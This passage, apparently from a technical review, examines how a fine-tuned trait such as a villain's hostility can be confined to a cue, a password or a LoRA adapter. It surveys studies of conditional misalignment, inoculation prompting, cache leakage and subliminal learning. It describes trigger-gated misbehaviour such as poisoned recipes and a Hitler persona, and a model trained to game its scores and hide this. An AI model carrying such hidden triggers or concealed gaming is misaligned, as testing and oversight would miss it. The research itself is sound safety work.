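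An appendix to the same paper reports that when good examples made up 20% of the finance data, the rate without the cue fell to 2.5% for Qwen, 6.25% for Llama and zero for Gemma. The main text's claim that mixing in good examples plays no role in creating the boundary therefore holds only for medicine, where there was almost no leak to remove.

### Mixing in good examples

Most developers would have some ordinary, well-behaved examples to add to the training data anyway. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that with such examples added, emergent misalignment often disappears from standard tests but comes back when the prompt resembles the training data. They call this conditional misalignment.

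In one experiment, researchers generated recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes, each containing something dangerous, such as oleander leaves, and harmless recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30% of the recipes were dangerous. Each test question had a plain version and a maritime-themed version.

With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and when a user asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. Neither user asked for a recipe. The model learned something closer to a rule about the sea than the narrow rule about fish dishes that the training data would have supported.

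GPT-4.1, trained on the same data, was worse at limiting the misalignment to cued prompts. Even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned, it gave misaligned answers to several of the plain questions.

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, which looks very different. They tested the models with no system prompt (text an operator places before the conversation) and with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

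| Model | No system prompt, mixes up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, including more than four times as much insecure code in the training data raised the misalignment rate under the coding prompt by less than three percentage points. The chat data prevented misaligned answers to ordinary questions but did little to prevent them when questions looked like code. On a few questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share rose, a pattern that the averages don't show.

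In this table, retention is high and the measured leak rate is low, as someone who wants a trait in only one context would hope, but nobody chose the cue. A template from the web framework Flask also brought out the misalignment, as did a fill-in-the-blank line of code. A note saying that the user was a professional Python programmer had a milder effect, and a real programmer might well mention this while asking about something else.

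The order of training matters too. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and on 10,000 helpful chats afterwards, only 0.41% of answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, compared with 22% after mixed training. The 0.41% is still about ten times the rate without the prompt. Later benign training seems to be a poor way to confine a trait, because it also removes most of the trait from the intended context.

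It does not always do so. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. Later safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on tests where the model had to carry out tasks as an agent. Good examples evidently give the most protection in contexts similar to their own.

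### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting began as a way to get rid of a trait that comes bundled with something useful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate it with maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, from which they want a model to learn only the capitals. It takes four steps:

1. Collect the training examples, which show the wanted and the unwanted trait together.
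2. Add a system prompt to every example that asks for the unwanted trait, here "You always speak in Spanish."
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples in the usual way.
4. Remove the added prompt when the model goes into use.

After this treatment, GPT-4.1 answered general questions in English but still often wrote in capitals. A single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by three quite different datasets, including insecure code. Anthropic describes a version its research fellows developed at the same time, in which the added instruction encourages the model to cheat on coding tests.

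It seems perverse to prevent a behaviour by asking for it, but the arithmetic of training makes it plausible. Training raises the probability of each word in the example answer. If the model gives that word probability *p*, the upward push on the word's score is

1 − *p*.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a polite model gives an angry word a probability of 2%. Training on that word pushes its score up with a strength of one minus the probability, or 0.98. If the system prompt contains an instruction to be angry, the probability might already be 70%, and the push drops to 0.30. The weights then need to change less to fit the data, so less change can spill over into other contexts. The change may also become tied to the prompt, because the prompt is present during training.

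Tan and colleagues have some evidence for this account. The added prompt has to describe the trait. A placebo prompt with nearly the same wording, but no mention of subtle errors in the code, did not prevent emergent misalignment. In another experiment, they taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob." then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method was much less effective with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals, so the account is probably incomplete.

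A developer who wants to keep the trait can use the same method and include the prompt whenever the trait is wanted. The studio would train its villain with a prompt such as "You are a furious villain" and send that prompt with every villain scene.

A model can still show the trait very often when the training prompt is present. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 learned from 90 examples to answer personal questions as Hitler if the user asked for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. For inoculation, they trained the model under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of the ten training runs, the model called itself Hitler in at most 1% of answers without the system prompt. With the prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%.

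Not every inoculated model behaves this way. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, found that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that some of the protection remained even when the training prompt was restored. This helps when the aim is to remove a trait, but is a drawback when the prompt is supposed to bring it back.

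### Prompts that resemble the cue

Other prompts can also bring out the trait in an inoculated model, and some of them are hard to anticipate. Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against emergent misalignment from insecure code and found that the prompt "You write secure code" could still elicit the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues got the same effect with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not elicit misalignment from the original GPT-4.1 or from a version trained on secure code.

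The Hitler persona came back after the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" and also after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which is the opposite of the instruction used in training. Results varied widely between training runs on the same data. With the funny prompt, some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of answers, so a developer who tested one run would have learned little about the next.

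Even when the cue is an invented word that no customer would type by chance, ordinary phrases can trigger the trait. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) put a special quarantine token in the system prompts during training on risky advice. The test prompts omitted the token, but some contained ordinary English that resembled the training prompts, such as "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode." Every such phrase raised misalignment. Negating the training prompt often failed to switch the behaviour off, though the strength of the effect varied a good deal between runs.

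One explanation is that fine-tuning links the trait to each word that keeps appearing before it. A later prompt that contains some of those words then brings out part of the trait, whatever the prompt as a whole means. This would explain why a negated prompt can work as a cue. If so, it might help to train the model on calm answers to prompts that contain the same words, until no single word predicts the trait.

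Shared wording explains at best part of why a prompt brings the trained behaviour back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared it with a measure taken from the model's hidden states. They inoculated two Qwen2.5 models against emergent misalignment from five kinds of harmful advice, and in a second experiment against writing in capitals. They then recorded how strongly each of many system prompts brought the behaviour back.

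Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's activations at one layer, *h*, just before it wrote its first word. They averaged these over the inoculated training examples to get a reference, μ, and scored each test prompt by

cos(*h*, μ) = (*h* · μ) / (‖*h*‖ × ‖μ‖),

which is 1 when *h* and μ point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For comparison, they used a separate language model to score how similar each prompt's text was to the training prompt. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the strength of the revived behaviour.

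| Behaviour | Model | Similarity of internal state | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative figures probably come from prompts that told the model not to use capitals. Their wording is close to the training prompt, but the model evidently processed them differently. A prompt that forbids a trait therefore sometimes acts as a cue for it, as with the Hitler persona, but a developer can't predict from the wording alone whether it will.

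Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the best correlation, which makes the internal measure look a little better than it is, and they did not show that the similar state causes the behaviour. Still, the result gives developers a practical way to screen a long list of prompts for likely leaks before sampling thousands of replies, though it can't identify prompts that are missing from the list.

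### Adding contrast examples

Plain inoculation puts the same prompt on every example, so the data never show how the model should behave under any other prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with stratified inoculation prompting, which needs a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one.

In a typical run the model sees 5,000 training examples. Of these, 3,750 show both traits and carry the inoculation prompt. The other 1,250 are repeats of just 250 clean examples, and these carry a variety of prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait. In the experiment on reckless financial advice, a clean answer might follow one of these:

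- a neutral prompt, such as "Be helpful."
- an irrelevant fact, such as "Honey can remain edible for very long periods."
- a request for the opposite, such as "You provide careful, responsible financial guidance."
- an instruction to reject the inoculation prompt, which it quotes in full.

The last two kinds are calm examples with prompts close to the cue, where plain inoculation still lets the trait appear. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the method on six pairs of traits, using five models in total. For each pair, they measured the average strength of the unwanted trait, from 0 to 100, under six kinds of prompt that did not request it, some of which were not used in training.

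| Unwanted trait | Plain inoculation | Stratified | Trained only on clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering agreement | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Writing in capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

The contrast examples reduced the leak in every row. In four of the six experiments, the model scored within about four points of a clean model, one never trained on the unwanted trait, or did better. Financial advice was the hardest to contain, as it was for Saxena, with a score of 28.6 compared with 3.9 for the clean model. For all three kinds of harmful advice, the prompts that caused the most leakage were those structured like the cue, such as "You give thorough financial advice."

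Emergent misalignment also fell. With the financial data, it dropped from 28.5% under plain inoculation to 12.6%, and with the sports data, it dropped from 11.0% to 2.1%. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 3.3% and 7.1%.

Repetition alone does not explain the improvement. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the clean examples just as often but left the inoculation prompt on all of them, the leak was larger than with varied prompts. Examples of the unwanted trait in the clean set also raise the leak considerably, whereas clean examples under the inoculation prompt do little harm to the rest. A developer who is unsure whether an example is clean should therefore put it under the inoculation prompt.

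That advice suits someone who wants to suppress the trait. Clean examples under the cue also weaken the cue's effect, roughly in proportion to their number, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues recommend adding them for that purpose. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) goes further and trains an inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt returns. The games studio wants the trait to appear on cue, so it should leave calm replies out of the examples with the villain's cue and add as many as it can under similar prompts, such as instructions to play a friendly innkeeper.

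The best result for confinement comes from the model that learned to write in French and also picked up the unwanted trait of writing in capitals. It scored 90.6 for capitals under the exact training prompt. It scored only 14.0 under other prompts with an explicit request for capitals, and averaged 5.2 under prompts without one. However, capitals are a simple surface feature, and hostility may well behave more like bad advice.

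### Why a tag held when a format did not

In Khan and Qin's experiments, anger trained in one text format spread to the others, while in Saxena's, misalignment appeared almost only when the tag instruction was present. The two set-ups seem alike. Each of Khan and Qin's models was trained on a single format, so the format was as constant in its training data as the tags were in Saxena's.

Features that stay constant during training do tend to become cues. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, show that training with a fixed but arbitrary prompt can stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent, even if the two are unrelated. They list formatting tokens and repeated phrases among the patterns that can have this effect. Something else must therefore explain why the two results differ.

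Part of the answer may be that chat is a poor cue because a chat model receives nearly every request as a chat message, quite possibly including a request for a story or a web page. If anger attaches to chat, it will appear almost everywhere. An instruction to use start and end tags is rare, so a trait that attaches to it will rarely appear. This fits the wide spread of anger from Khan and Qin's chats.

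Another difference is that Khan and Qin measured a directly trained trait, while Saxena measured a side effect of training. Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured both outcomes in models trained with a cue and in models trained without one, so their results allow a comparison between the two. In the runs below, every training example showed the unwanted trait, and the test prompt was a standard instruction to be helpful.

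| Measure | Trained without a cue | Trained with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful financial advice (score out of 100) | 94.5 | 84.2 |
| Emergent misalignment after financial data | 81.0% | 28.4% |
| Dangerous sports advice (score out of 100) | 86.1 | 69.6 |
| Emergent misalignment after sports data | 40.9% | 17.2% |

The cue removed more than half of the side effects and left most of the trained behaviour in place. Khan and Qin's anger is a trained behaviour, so a tag might have contained it much less well than Saxena's results suggest. The tag might still have worked, since the same procedure cut the score for capitals from 90.5 to 9.1. Adding Saxena's tag instruction to Khan and Qin's 600 angry chats, and changing nothing else, would test this.

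### An edge that nobody can list

No one can list all the prompts that will set a trait off, so it helps to make the main cue something users cannot send. Dymkiewicz and colleagues add a password to the inoculation prompt on the examples that show the unwanted trait. Some clean examples carry the same prompt with a wrong password or none, so the model has to learn that the trait depends on the correct password. Dymkiewicz and colleagues mostly used "dziew", which is a single token in each of their models.

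In all six experiments, the correct password brought out far more of the trait than the most effective wrong or altered one. The studio's server could add the password in villain scenes and delete it from anything a player types. Ordinary code, which anyone can check, would then enforce part of the boundary. The rest would still depend on the weights, because other prompts may put the model into a similar state without the password. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested a fixed set of prompts and did not search for new ones that might do this.

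More testing with the same kind of prompt doesn't solve this. If *n* independent replies to one kind of prompt include no hostile ones, the true leak rate for that kind is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The GPT-4o model with 20% poisoned recipes gave 800 answers to the eight plain questions, none of them misaligned, so its leak rate on those questions is below about 0.4%. That bound is correct, but it doesn't apply to the fishing-trip prompt, where the leak rate was 8.7%.

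A learned boundary is therefore more reliable when the developer controls the prompts. If a game builds every prompt from its own templates and the player's menu choices, the developer could test each template after each training run and expect similar behaviour in use. At a help desk, customers type whatever they like, and some will try to provoke the model. Training with a cue and good contrast examples may greatly reduce the average leak rate there, but the developer cannot guarantee a maximum rate for untested prompts.

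## Keeping the trait in a separate adapter

A cue leaves the hostile and polite behaviour in the same set of weights. With an adapter, the games studio can store its villain's hostility in a separate file and run the help desk without it. Nothing the adapter learned can then reach the help desk through the weights, whatever a customer types. The hostility can still reach the help desk by other routes, some of which are easy to overlook.

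### The arithmetic of an adapter

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A layer of the base model takes an input *x* and computes *W*₀ *x*, where *W*₀ is one of these matrices. LoRA leaves *W*₀ as it is and adds a correction:

*h* = *W*₀ *x* + (α / *r*) × *B* *A* *x*.

The matrix *A* compresses the input to *r* numbers, where *r* is the adapter's rank, and *B* expands them back to full size. The developer chooses a constant, α, to set the size of the correction. Fine-tuning changes only *A* and *B*.

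The compression makes adapters small. A matrix of 4096 by 4096 holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, *A* and *B* hold 16 × 4096 weights each, or 131,072 together, about 0.8% as many. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts a typical adapter at around 1% of the model's size. In its example, 500 adapters of 2 GB each fill a terabyte, so a studio could store one for every character in a game.

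A toy layer with invented numbers shows the adapter's possible settings. The input *x* is (2, 1), *W*₀ returns its input unchanged, and the second output number stands for anger. The adapter has rank *r* = 1 and α = 2. Its *A* adds the two inputs to get 3, and its *B* multiplies that sum by 0 for the first output and 0.5 for the second, giving (0, 1.5). Scaling by α / *r* = 2 makes the correction (0, 3).

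| Adapter | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Off | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Half strength | (2, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 3) | (2, 2.5) |
| On | (2, 1) + (0, 3) | (2, 4) |
| Merged into *W*₀ | one matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 2), applied to (2, 1) | (2, 4) |

With the adapter off, the layer computes *W*₀ *x*, as it does in the base model. The next layer therefore receives the same input and produces the same output as in the base model, and so on through the last layer. The model then assigns the same probability as the base model to every possible next word. This holds for every prompt, including untested ones. Sampling could not establish this kind of guarantee for a model trained with a cue.

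The argument holds for exact arithmetic, but computers round. The same calculation can give slightly different results when the software adds the numbers in a different order, and occasionally the difference changes which word the model picks. In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, Rajput (2026) ran a maths adapter on 120 problems in two ways that should be mathematically equivalent, and the runs differed on 3 of them. Rounding is the likely cause, though Rajput did not trace it. Rounding differences have no particular tendency to make the output hostile.

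While the adapter is on, the off-state argument offers nothing. The adapter is then as broadly hostile as its training made it. The anger that spread so widely in Khan and Qin's models came from LoRA adapters. If a player interrupts a villain scene to ask about a refund, the villain's adapter will write the answer. Any mistake in deciding when the adapter is on becomes a leak at full strength. A developer could lower the stakes by also training the adapter with a cue, so that a wrongly loaded adapter finds no cue and perhaps behaves. (Some developers use adapters for the opposite purpose and collect an unwanted trait in one in order to throw it away.)

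### Merging, partial strength and sums

The correction costs a little extra computation at each layer, and a developer can avoid this by merging. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write LoRA as a change to the matrix itself:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α / *r*) × *B* *A*.

Merging means computing *W* once and saving it in place of *W*₀. The output is the same as with the adapter on, as the last row of the table shows, but the adapter can no longer be switched off. Nobody can tell from the rows (1, 0) and (1, 2) which part came from the base model. A developer who kept a copy of the adapter can still subtract it, apart from rounding error, and one who kept the base model can reload it. Anyone who has only the merged file has an ordinary hostile fine-tune, and its hostility spreads as it does in other such models.

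Running the adapter at partial strength may not weaken the trait proportionally. In the toy layer, half the adapter adds half the anger, but a real model has dozens of layers with non-linear steps between them. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, tested partial strengths of an adapter that suppresses a verbal tic, the "not X, but Y" style of self-correction, in Italian texts generated by Qwen2.5-7B. The tic's overall frequency fell at every step, from 61.4 per 10,000 words with the adapter off to 4.7 at full strength. It had disappeared from speeches by half strength, but in promotional texts it rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at quarter strength before falling. Each genre's figure comes from only 12 texts, so the rise may be chance. A studio that runs a villain's adapter at half strength to get a mildly irritable shopkeeper would still have to measure the result.

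The equation also lets a developer run several adapters at once by adding their corrections, each with its own coefficient:

*W* = *W*₀ + *w*₁ × Δ*W*₁ + *w*₂ × Δ*W*₂ + …

where Δ*W* is one adapter's whole correction. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, trained four persona adapters separately for a small Qwen3 model: warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. For a user who wanted two of these at once, they mixed adapters. Plain addition and plain averaging did worse in their validation tests than a rule that also uses the opposite personas. For a warm and concise answer, with the strength of both traits set to 1, the rule gives the warm and concise adapters a coefficient of 0.75 each and the impersonal and thorough ones −0.25 each.

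A judge model then compared each mixture with the two adapters that went into it. A 50% win rate means the mixture was no better.

| Mixture | Win rate against the warm or impersonal adapter alone | Win rate against the concise or thorough adapter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and concise | 89% | 72% |
| Warm and thorough | 81% | 47% |
| Impersonal and concise | 51% | 53% |
| Impersonal and thorough | 66% | 63% |

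Some combinations clearly worked, while others did little more than one of their adapters did alone. This is to be expected, because each adapter was trained alone on the base model. In a mixture, the first layer's output includes the other adapter's changes, so from the second layer on, each adapter receives inputs that did not occur in its training.

If the studio combines its villain adapter with one that knows the game's lore, it should expect either of them to come out weaker or stranger than alone. It should also not expect a polite adapter to neutralise the villain, because two corrections cancel only if one is exactly the negative of the other, and nothing in training on polite text ensures that. As long as the hostile adapter's coefficient is not zero, it affects every word of the reply, and the guarantee that holds when the adapter is off no longer applies.

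### Attention states left in the cache

A language model uses information from earlier in the conversation through attention. For every token, each attention layer computes a key, which helps determine how much weight the token gets when later tokens are processed, and a value, which holds the information it contributes. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so servers cache them instead of recomputing them for each new token.

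An adapter on the attention layers changes what goes into this cache. In the notation of *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025), the input *X* meets the base matrix *W*ᴷ plus the adapter's own matrix Δᴷ, so the keys are

*K* = *X* (*W*ᴷ + Δᴷ),

and the values change in the same way. Suppose a server processes a villain scene with the adapter on, switches the adapter off, and continues from the stored cache. The weights in use are now the base model's, but they are reading keys and values that the base model would never have produced. The off-state argument no longer applies, because it assumed that every earlier token had passed through the base model too.

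There is some evidence that activations computed with an adapter on can carry its trait after it is turned off. Nief and colleagues worked with adapters that gave a model a preference for a particular animal. When they turned the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt and left it off everywhere else, including the answer, most of the preference for cats or eagles remained. The preference also appeared when they copied activations from a model with the adapter into one without it that had a different system prompt. Copying into the last token before the answer did not work, which suggests that the signal has to reach later tokens through attention. A cache computed with the adapter on and reused after it is turned off would supply the same kind of signal.

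Rajput's main experiment suggests the opposite. The base model read the prompt, and the adapter took over only at the prompt's last token, writing the answer from the base model's cache. On questions about 2,000-token passages, the base model scored 42.7, the adapter working normally scored 69.4, and the adapter using the base model's cache scored 62.8. The adapter thus kept about three quarters of its improvement despite having read almost none of the text. On maths, the loss was 4.6 percentage points for one adapter and 0.8 for a second trained from a different random start, so its size is uncertain. For skills, the weights that generate the answer seem to matter most, and one might guess that a polite model continuing from a hostile cache would stay mostly polite. Neither Rajput nor Nief and colleagues tested that case, and results for a preference for wolves or cats may not carry over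 to contempt for the user.

Software can fix this problem. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, stores cached text in blocks and looks each one up by a hash, a short code computed from the block's contents. According to vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation, the hash can include the adapter's identifier as well as the tokens, so a block computed with the villain's adapter never matches a request for the base model, even if the words are identical. The operator can also add a secret value, called a salt, to keep different customers' caches separate.

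Changing the adapter means recomputing cached values, which engineers are trying to avoid. *LRAgent* (2026) describes a design in which several agents share one base model and each have their own adapter. It splits the cached values into a base part and an adapter part, and all agents reuse the base part. The first agent's adapter still affects the base part, because that part's inputs come from earlier layers where the adapter was active. The design relies on the observation that the base parts are highly similar across agents, and a second version shares the adapter part too. This is sensible for agents that differ only in skill, but an operator should leave a hostile adapter out of such a scheme until somebody has checked the tone of the other agents.

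### Switching the adapter on partway through

A cleaner way to share the cache is to fix the exact token at which the adapter starts. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, developed a version of this for auditing. They wanted a second persona that would honestly report what the main model had done wrong, without changing the main model. It works in five steps:

1. The main model answers the user with the adapter off.
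2. The software replaces the marker that ends the answer with a special token.
3. The adapter comes on, and a short text asks for a review of the answer.
4. The adapted model writes the review and ends it with a verdict of pass or fail.
5. The software cuts the review from the conversation before the next turn.

The honest persona cannot affect what users read, because the adapter is off during the answer and the main model never receives the review. The studio wants the same containment for a hostile persona.

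In the plain version, the adapter is on for the whole text when the persona writes its review, so the server has to reprocess the conversation with the adapter on. The LoRA mask variant keeps the adapter off for every token before the special token, in both training and use. The persona then works from the states the main model produced, and the server can reuse the main model's cache.

Dietz and colleagues measured how much the mask reduced performance, using a version of Llama-3.3-70B that cheats on its scoring. The model has learned to add features that it associates with higher scores, such as a country's population in brackets, and never to disclose this. The persona's task was to identify which answers contained such features.

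| Training data for the persona | Mask | Cheating answers caught | Honest answers cleared | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the normal model | No | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| From the normal model | Yes | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| From the cheating model | No | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| From the cheating model | Yes | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

The mask lowered performance by 9 to 11 percentage points. One masked persona missed cheating, while the other flagged honest answers as cheating. Dietz and colleagues suggest that an adapter that is on from the start can mark suspicious passages as it reads them and use the marks later, and that the mask prevents this. They trained each version only once, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. They also propose reserving a few neurons where the persona can store information while the main model runs, but they have not built this.

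An adapter for an angry villain may need less preparation than one for an auditor, because rudeness is mostly a matter of how one answers, and a masked adapter can still use the base model's full representation of the scene. It is not known whether retention would suffer, but a small experiment could settle it.

The mask protects the cache in one direction only. *Activated LoRA* (2025), which uses the same principle to speed up serving, states that the base model and every adapter can share the cache for text before the activation point, but the base model or another adapter must reprocess any text that an adapter generated. A studio can therefore have the villain reply to a shared scene with little extra computation, but must recompute the villain's lines for the next speaker.

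### Isolation on shared servers

Operators usually run many adapters on one server, which holds a single copy of the base model and processes requests for different adapters in the same batch. Help-desk questions and villain scenes may therefore pass through the same chip at the same time, and only the software's bookkeeping keeps each adapter's correction on its own request.

Research on these systems mostly concerns speed. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters* (also the source of the size estimate) reports interference between adapters in the form of delay, with requests for a small adapter waiting longer when they share a server with a large one. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) concerns secrecy. It describes a way to protect the owner and user of a single fixed adapter from each other on hardware that neither controls, and leaves isolation between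 several adapters to future work. There seem to be few, if any, published tests of whether one adapter's behaviour shows up in another's replies.

An operator could run a simple test by sending a few thousand help-desk questions to the base model on an otherwise idle server, always taking the most probable next word, and then repeating the run while other users keep the hostile adapter busy. If the server applies the adapter only to the requests meant for it, the two sets of answers should differ only through rounding. Batching alone can change the rounding, so the operator would need a third run with a harmless adapter in place of the hostile one. More differences in the hostile run than in the harmless run, or angrier ones, would mean that the hostile adapter had affected the base model's answers.

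### Hostile text left in the conversation

The routes so far involve weights and stored numbers, which careful software can keep apart, but text is harder to contain. When a villain scene and a help-desk question are in the same conversation, the villain's lines appear in the base model's context as its own earlier replies, and language models tend to continue the text they are given.

Emergent misalignment can also occur without fine-tuning. A few examples of bad advice in the prompt can lead an unmodified model to misbehave on unrelated questions, which is called in-context emergent misalignment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what this effect depends on in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. In the experiment closest to the studio's problem, they built chat histories in which the assistant had given reckless advice on money or extreme sports, and the user then asked about something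 else. In half of the tests the user's last message was neutral, and in the other half it told the model to keep to the pattern, style and attitude of the earlier replies.

After a neutral message, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers between 0 and 4.8% of the time. The instruction to continue raised Gemini's rate by about 45 percentage points. Grok reached 35.2% after the financial advice and 19.0% after the sports advice. When the same advice appeared as the output of a software tool rather than as the assistant's own words, Grok stayed below 2% even with the instruction, while Gemini's rate was similar in both cases.

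Bad text in the history is therefore not enough by itself, at least for these two models. But requests to continue are common. A player might type "keep talking to me like that", or a studio's system prompt might ask the model to stay consistent with the conversation. Susceptibility also varies widely between models. In a related test, Gemini's misalignment rate was 30 to 32 points higher when the harmful answers appeared as examples to imitate than when the same answers appeared as quoted documents. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such gap.

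Liu and colleagues studied dangerous advice, but a model that resists such advice may still pick up a tone. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) suggests that tone does carry over. When a different model takes over a conversation at the fifth turn, its reply shifts towards the style of the model that wrote the first four. Paraphrasing the earlier turns removes much of the shift. Rewriting them in a third model's style shifts the reply towards that style instead, and multiplies the odds of attributing the reply to the third model by about seven (about three under a stricter analysis). Since the rewriting keeps most of the content, the new model must be copying the style.

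Content also carries over. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested conversations about a passage of text and found that the new model sometimes keeps its predecessor's answers when it could have checked the passage. Switching between variants of GPT-5 made almost no difference to the scores. A base model and its own fine-tune are even more similar, so switching between them should also have little effect on scores. That continuity may not be desirable when the fine-tune is hostile, because the base model could carry over hostile content from the earlier replies.

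The safest remedy is to cut the persona's text from the history before the main model continues, as Dietz and colleagues do. But if a customer then complains about what the villain just said, the studio's help desk will have no record of it. Replacing the scene with a neutral paraphrase would keep the facts while removing most of the style.

Labelling harmful text as untrusted is a third possibility. Liu and colleagues put harmful answers and an instruction to imitate them into a user's message, and Gemini gave misaligned answers 40 to 56% of the time. When they added a system message that marked this text as untrusted evidence, Gemini gave no misaligned answers in 105 tries in each of four set-ups. That is a large effect for one added message, but nobody was trying to get around it.

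### Training on the adapter's output

The slowest way for the trait to spread is through the next model's training data, which often includes logs of what a company's earlier models wrote. Even if a studio filters the villain's logs for insults, the trait can pass through text that shows no sign of it.

This is subliminal learning, which researchers first described in 2025. Nief and colleagues reproduce the standard demonstration. They instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as wolves, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They filter out every answer that contains anything but numbers. They then train a student, the same model without the instructions, on 10,000 of these lists and ask it for its favourite animal.

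Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. A student with a rank-32 adapter, trained under Qwen's standard system prompt, named it in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt and 12.9% when tested without it. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile. It depends on using the same context in training and in use, it peaks at an adapter rank that differs from animal to animal, and it vanishes when training updates all the student's weights instead of just an adapter. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

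Broad misalignment appears to pass from teacher to student model more easily than a preference for wolves does. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful answers on medicine or sport, then had this teacher model answer harmless questions on many subjects. A second language model removed every answer that looked at all misaligned, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest. They repeated this with school competition maths in place of the general questions.

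| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Llama before any of this training | 6.7% |
| Teacher | 83.3% |
| Student trained on the teacher's filtered general answers | 57.6% |
| Student trained on the teacher's maths answers | 25.6% |

The 57.6% may overstate the hidden part of the transfer, because an answer about money or health can be slightly bad in ways that a filter misses. This is unlikely in a worked maths problem, yet the student trained on maths still misbehaved almost four times as often as the original model. The maths training itself probably didn't cause this, because in other runs Askin and colleagues corrected misaligned students by training them on maths with a well-behaved teacher.

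The two groups disagree about how robust the effect is, even for nearly the same Llama model, and their set-ups differ too much to settle it. For example, lists of digits carry far less information than prose. Askin and colleagues also trained their students with LoRA, so their results do not test the claim that full fine-tuning removes the effect. Neither group worked with anger. However, game logs are prose, and a studio training a student on its villain's logs would naturally use its own base model, which is the pairing both experiments used.

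If the studio trains its next base model on such logs, switching off the villain's adapter will restore the new *W*₀ exactly, including any hostility it has picked up. The studio can prevent this by recording which adapter produced each reply and excluding all of the villain's replies from training, but not by filtering the logs by content.

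## Collecting the trait in a removable part during training

Leaving hostile text out of the training data works only if the developer doesn't need the model to learn anything else from that text. Suppose the games studio wants its help-desk model to learn from years of replies by human staff, and the staff who knew the game best were also the rudest. An adapter trained on those replies would learn both the answers and the rudeness, and switching the adapter off would remove both.

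*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports a real case of this in models that wrote counterspeech, meaning replies that push back against toxic comments. Fine-tuning on Reddit conversations multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. Between 3.1% and 13.3% of the replies from the fine-tuned versions crossed the toxicity threshold, compared with none from the versions without fine-tuning.

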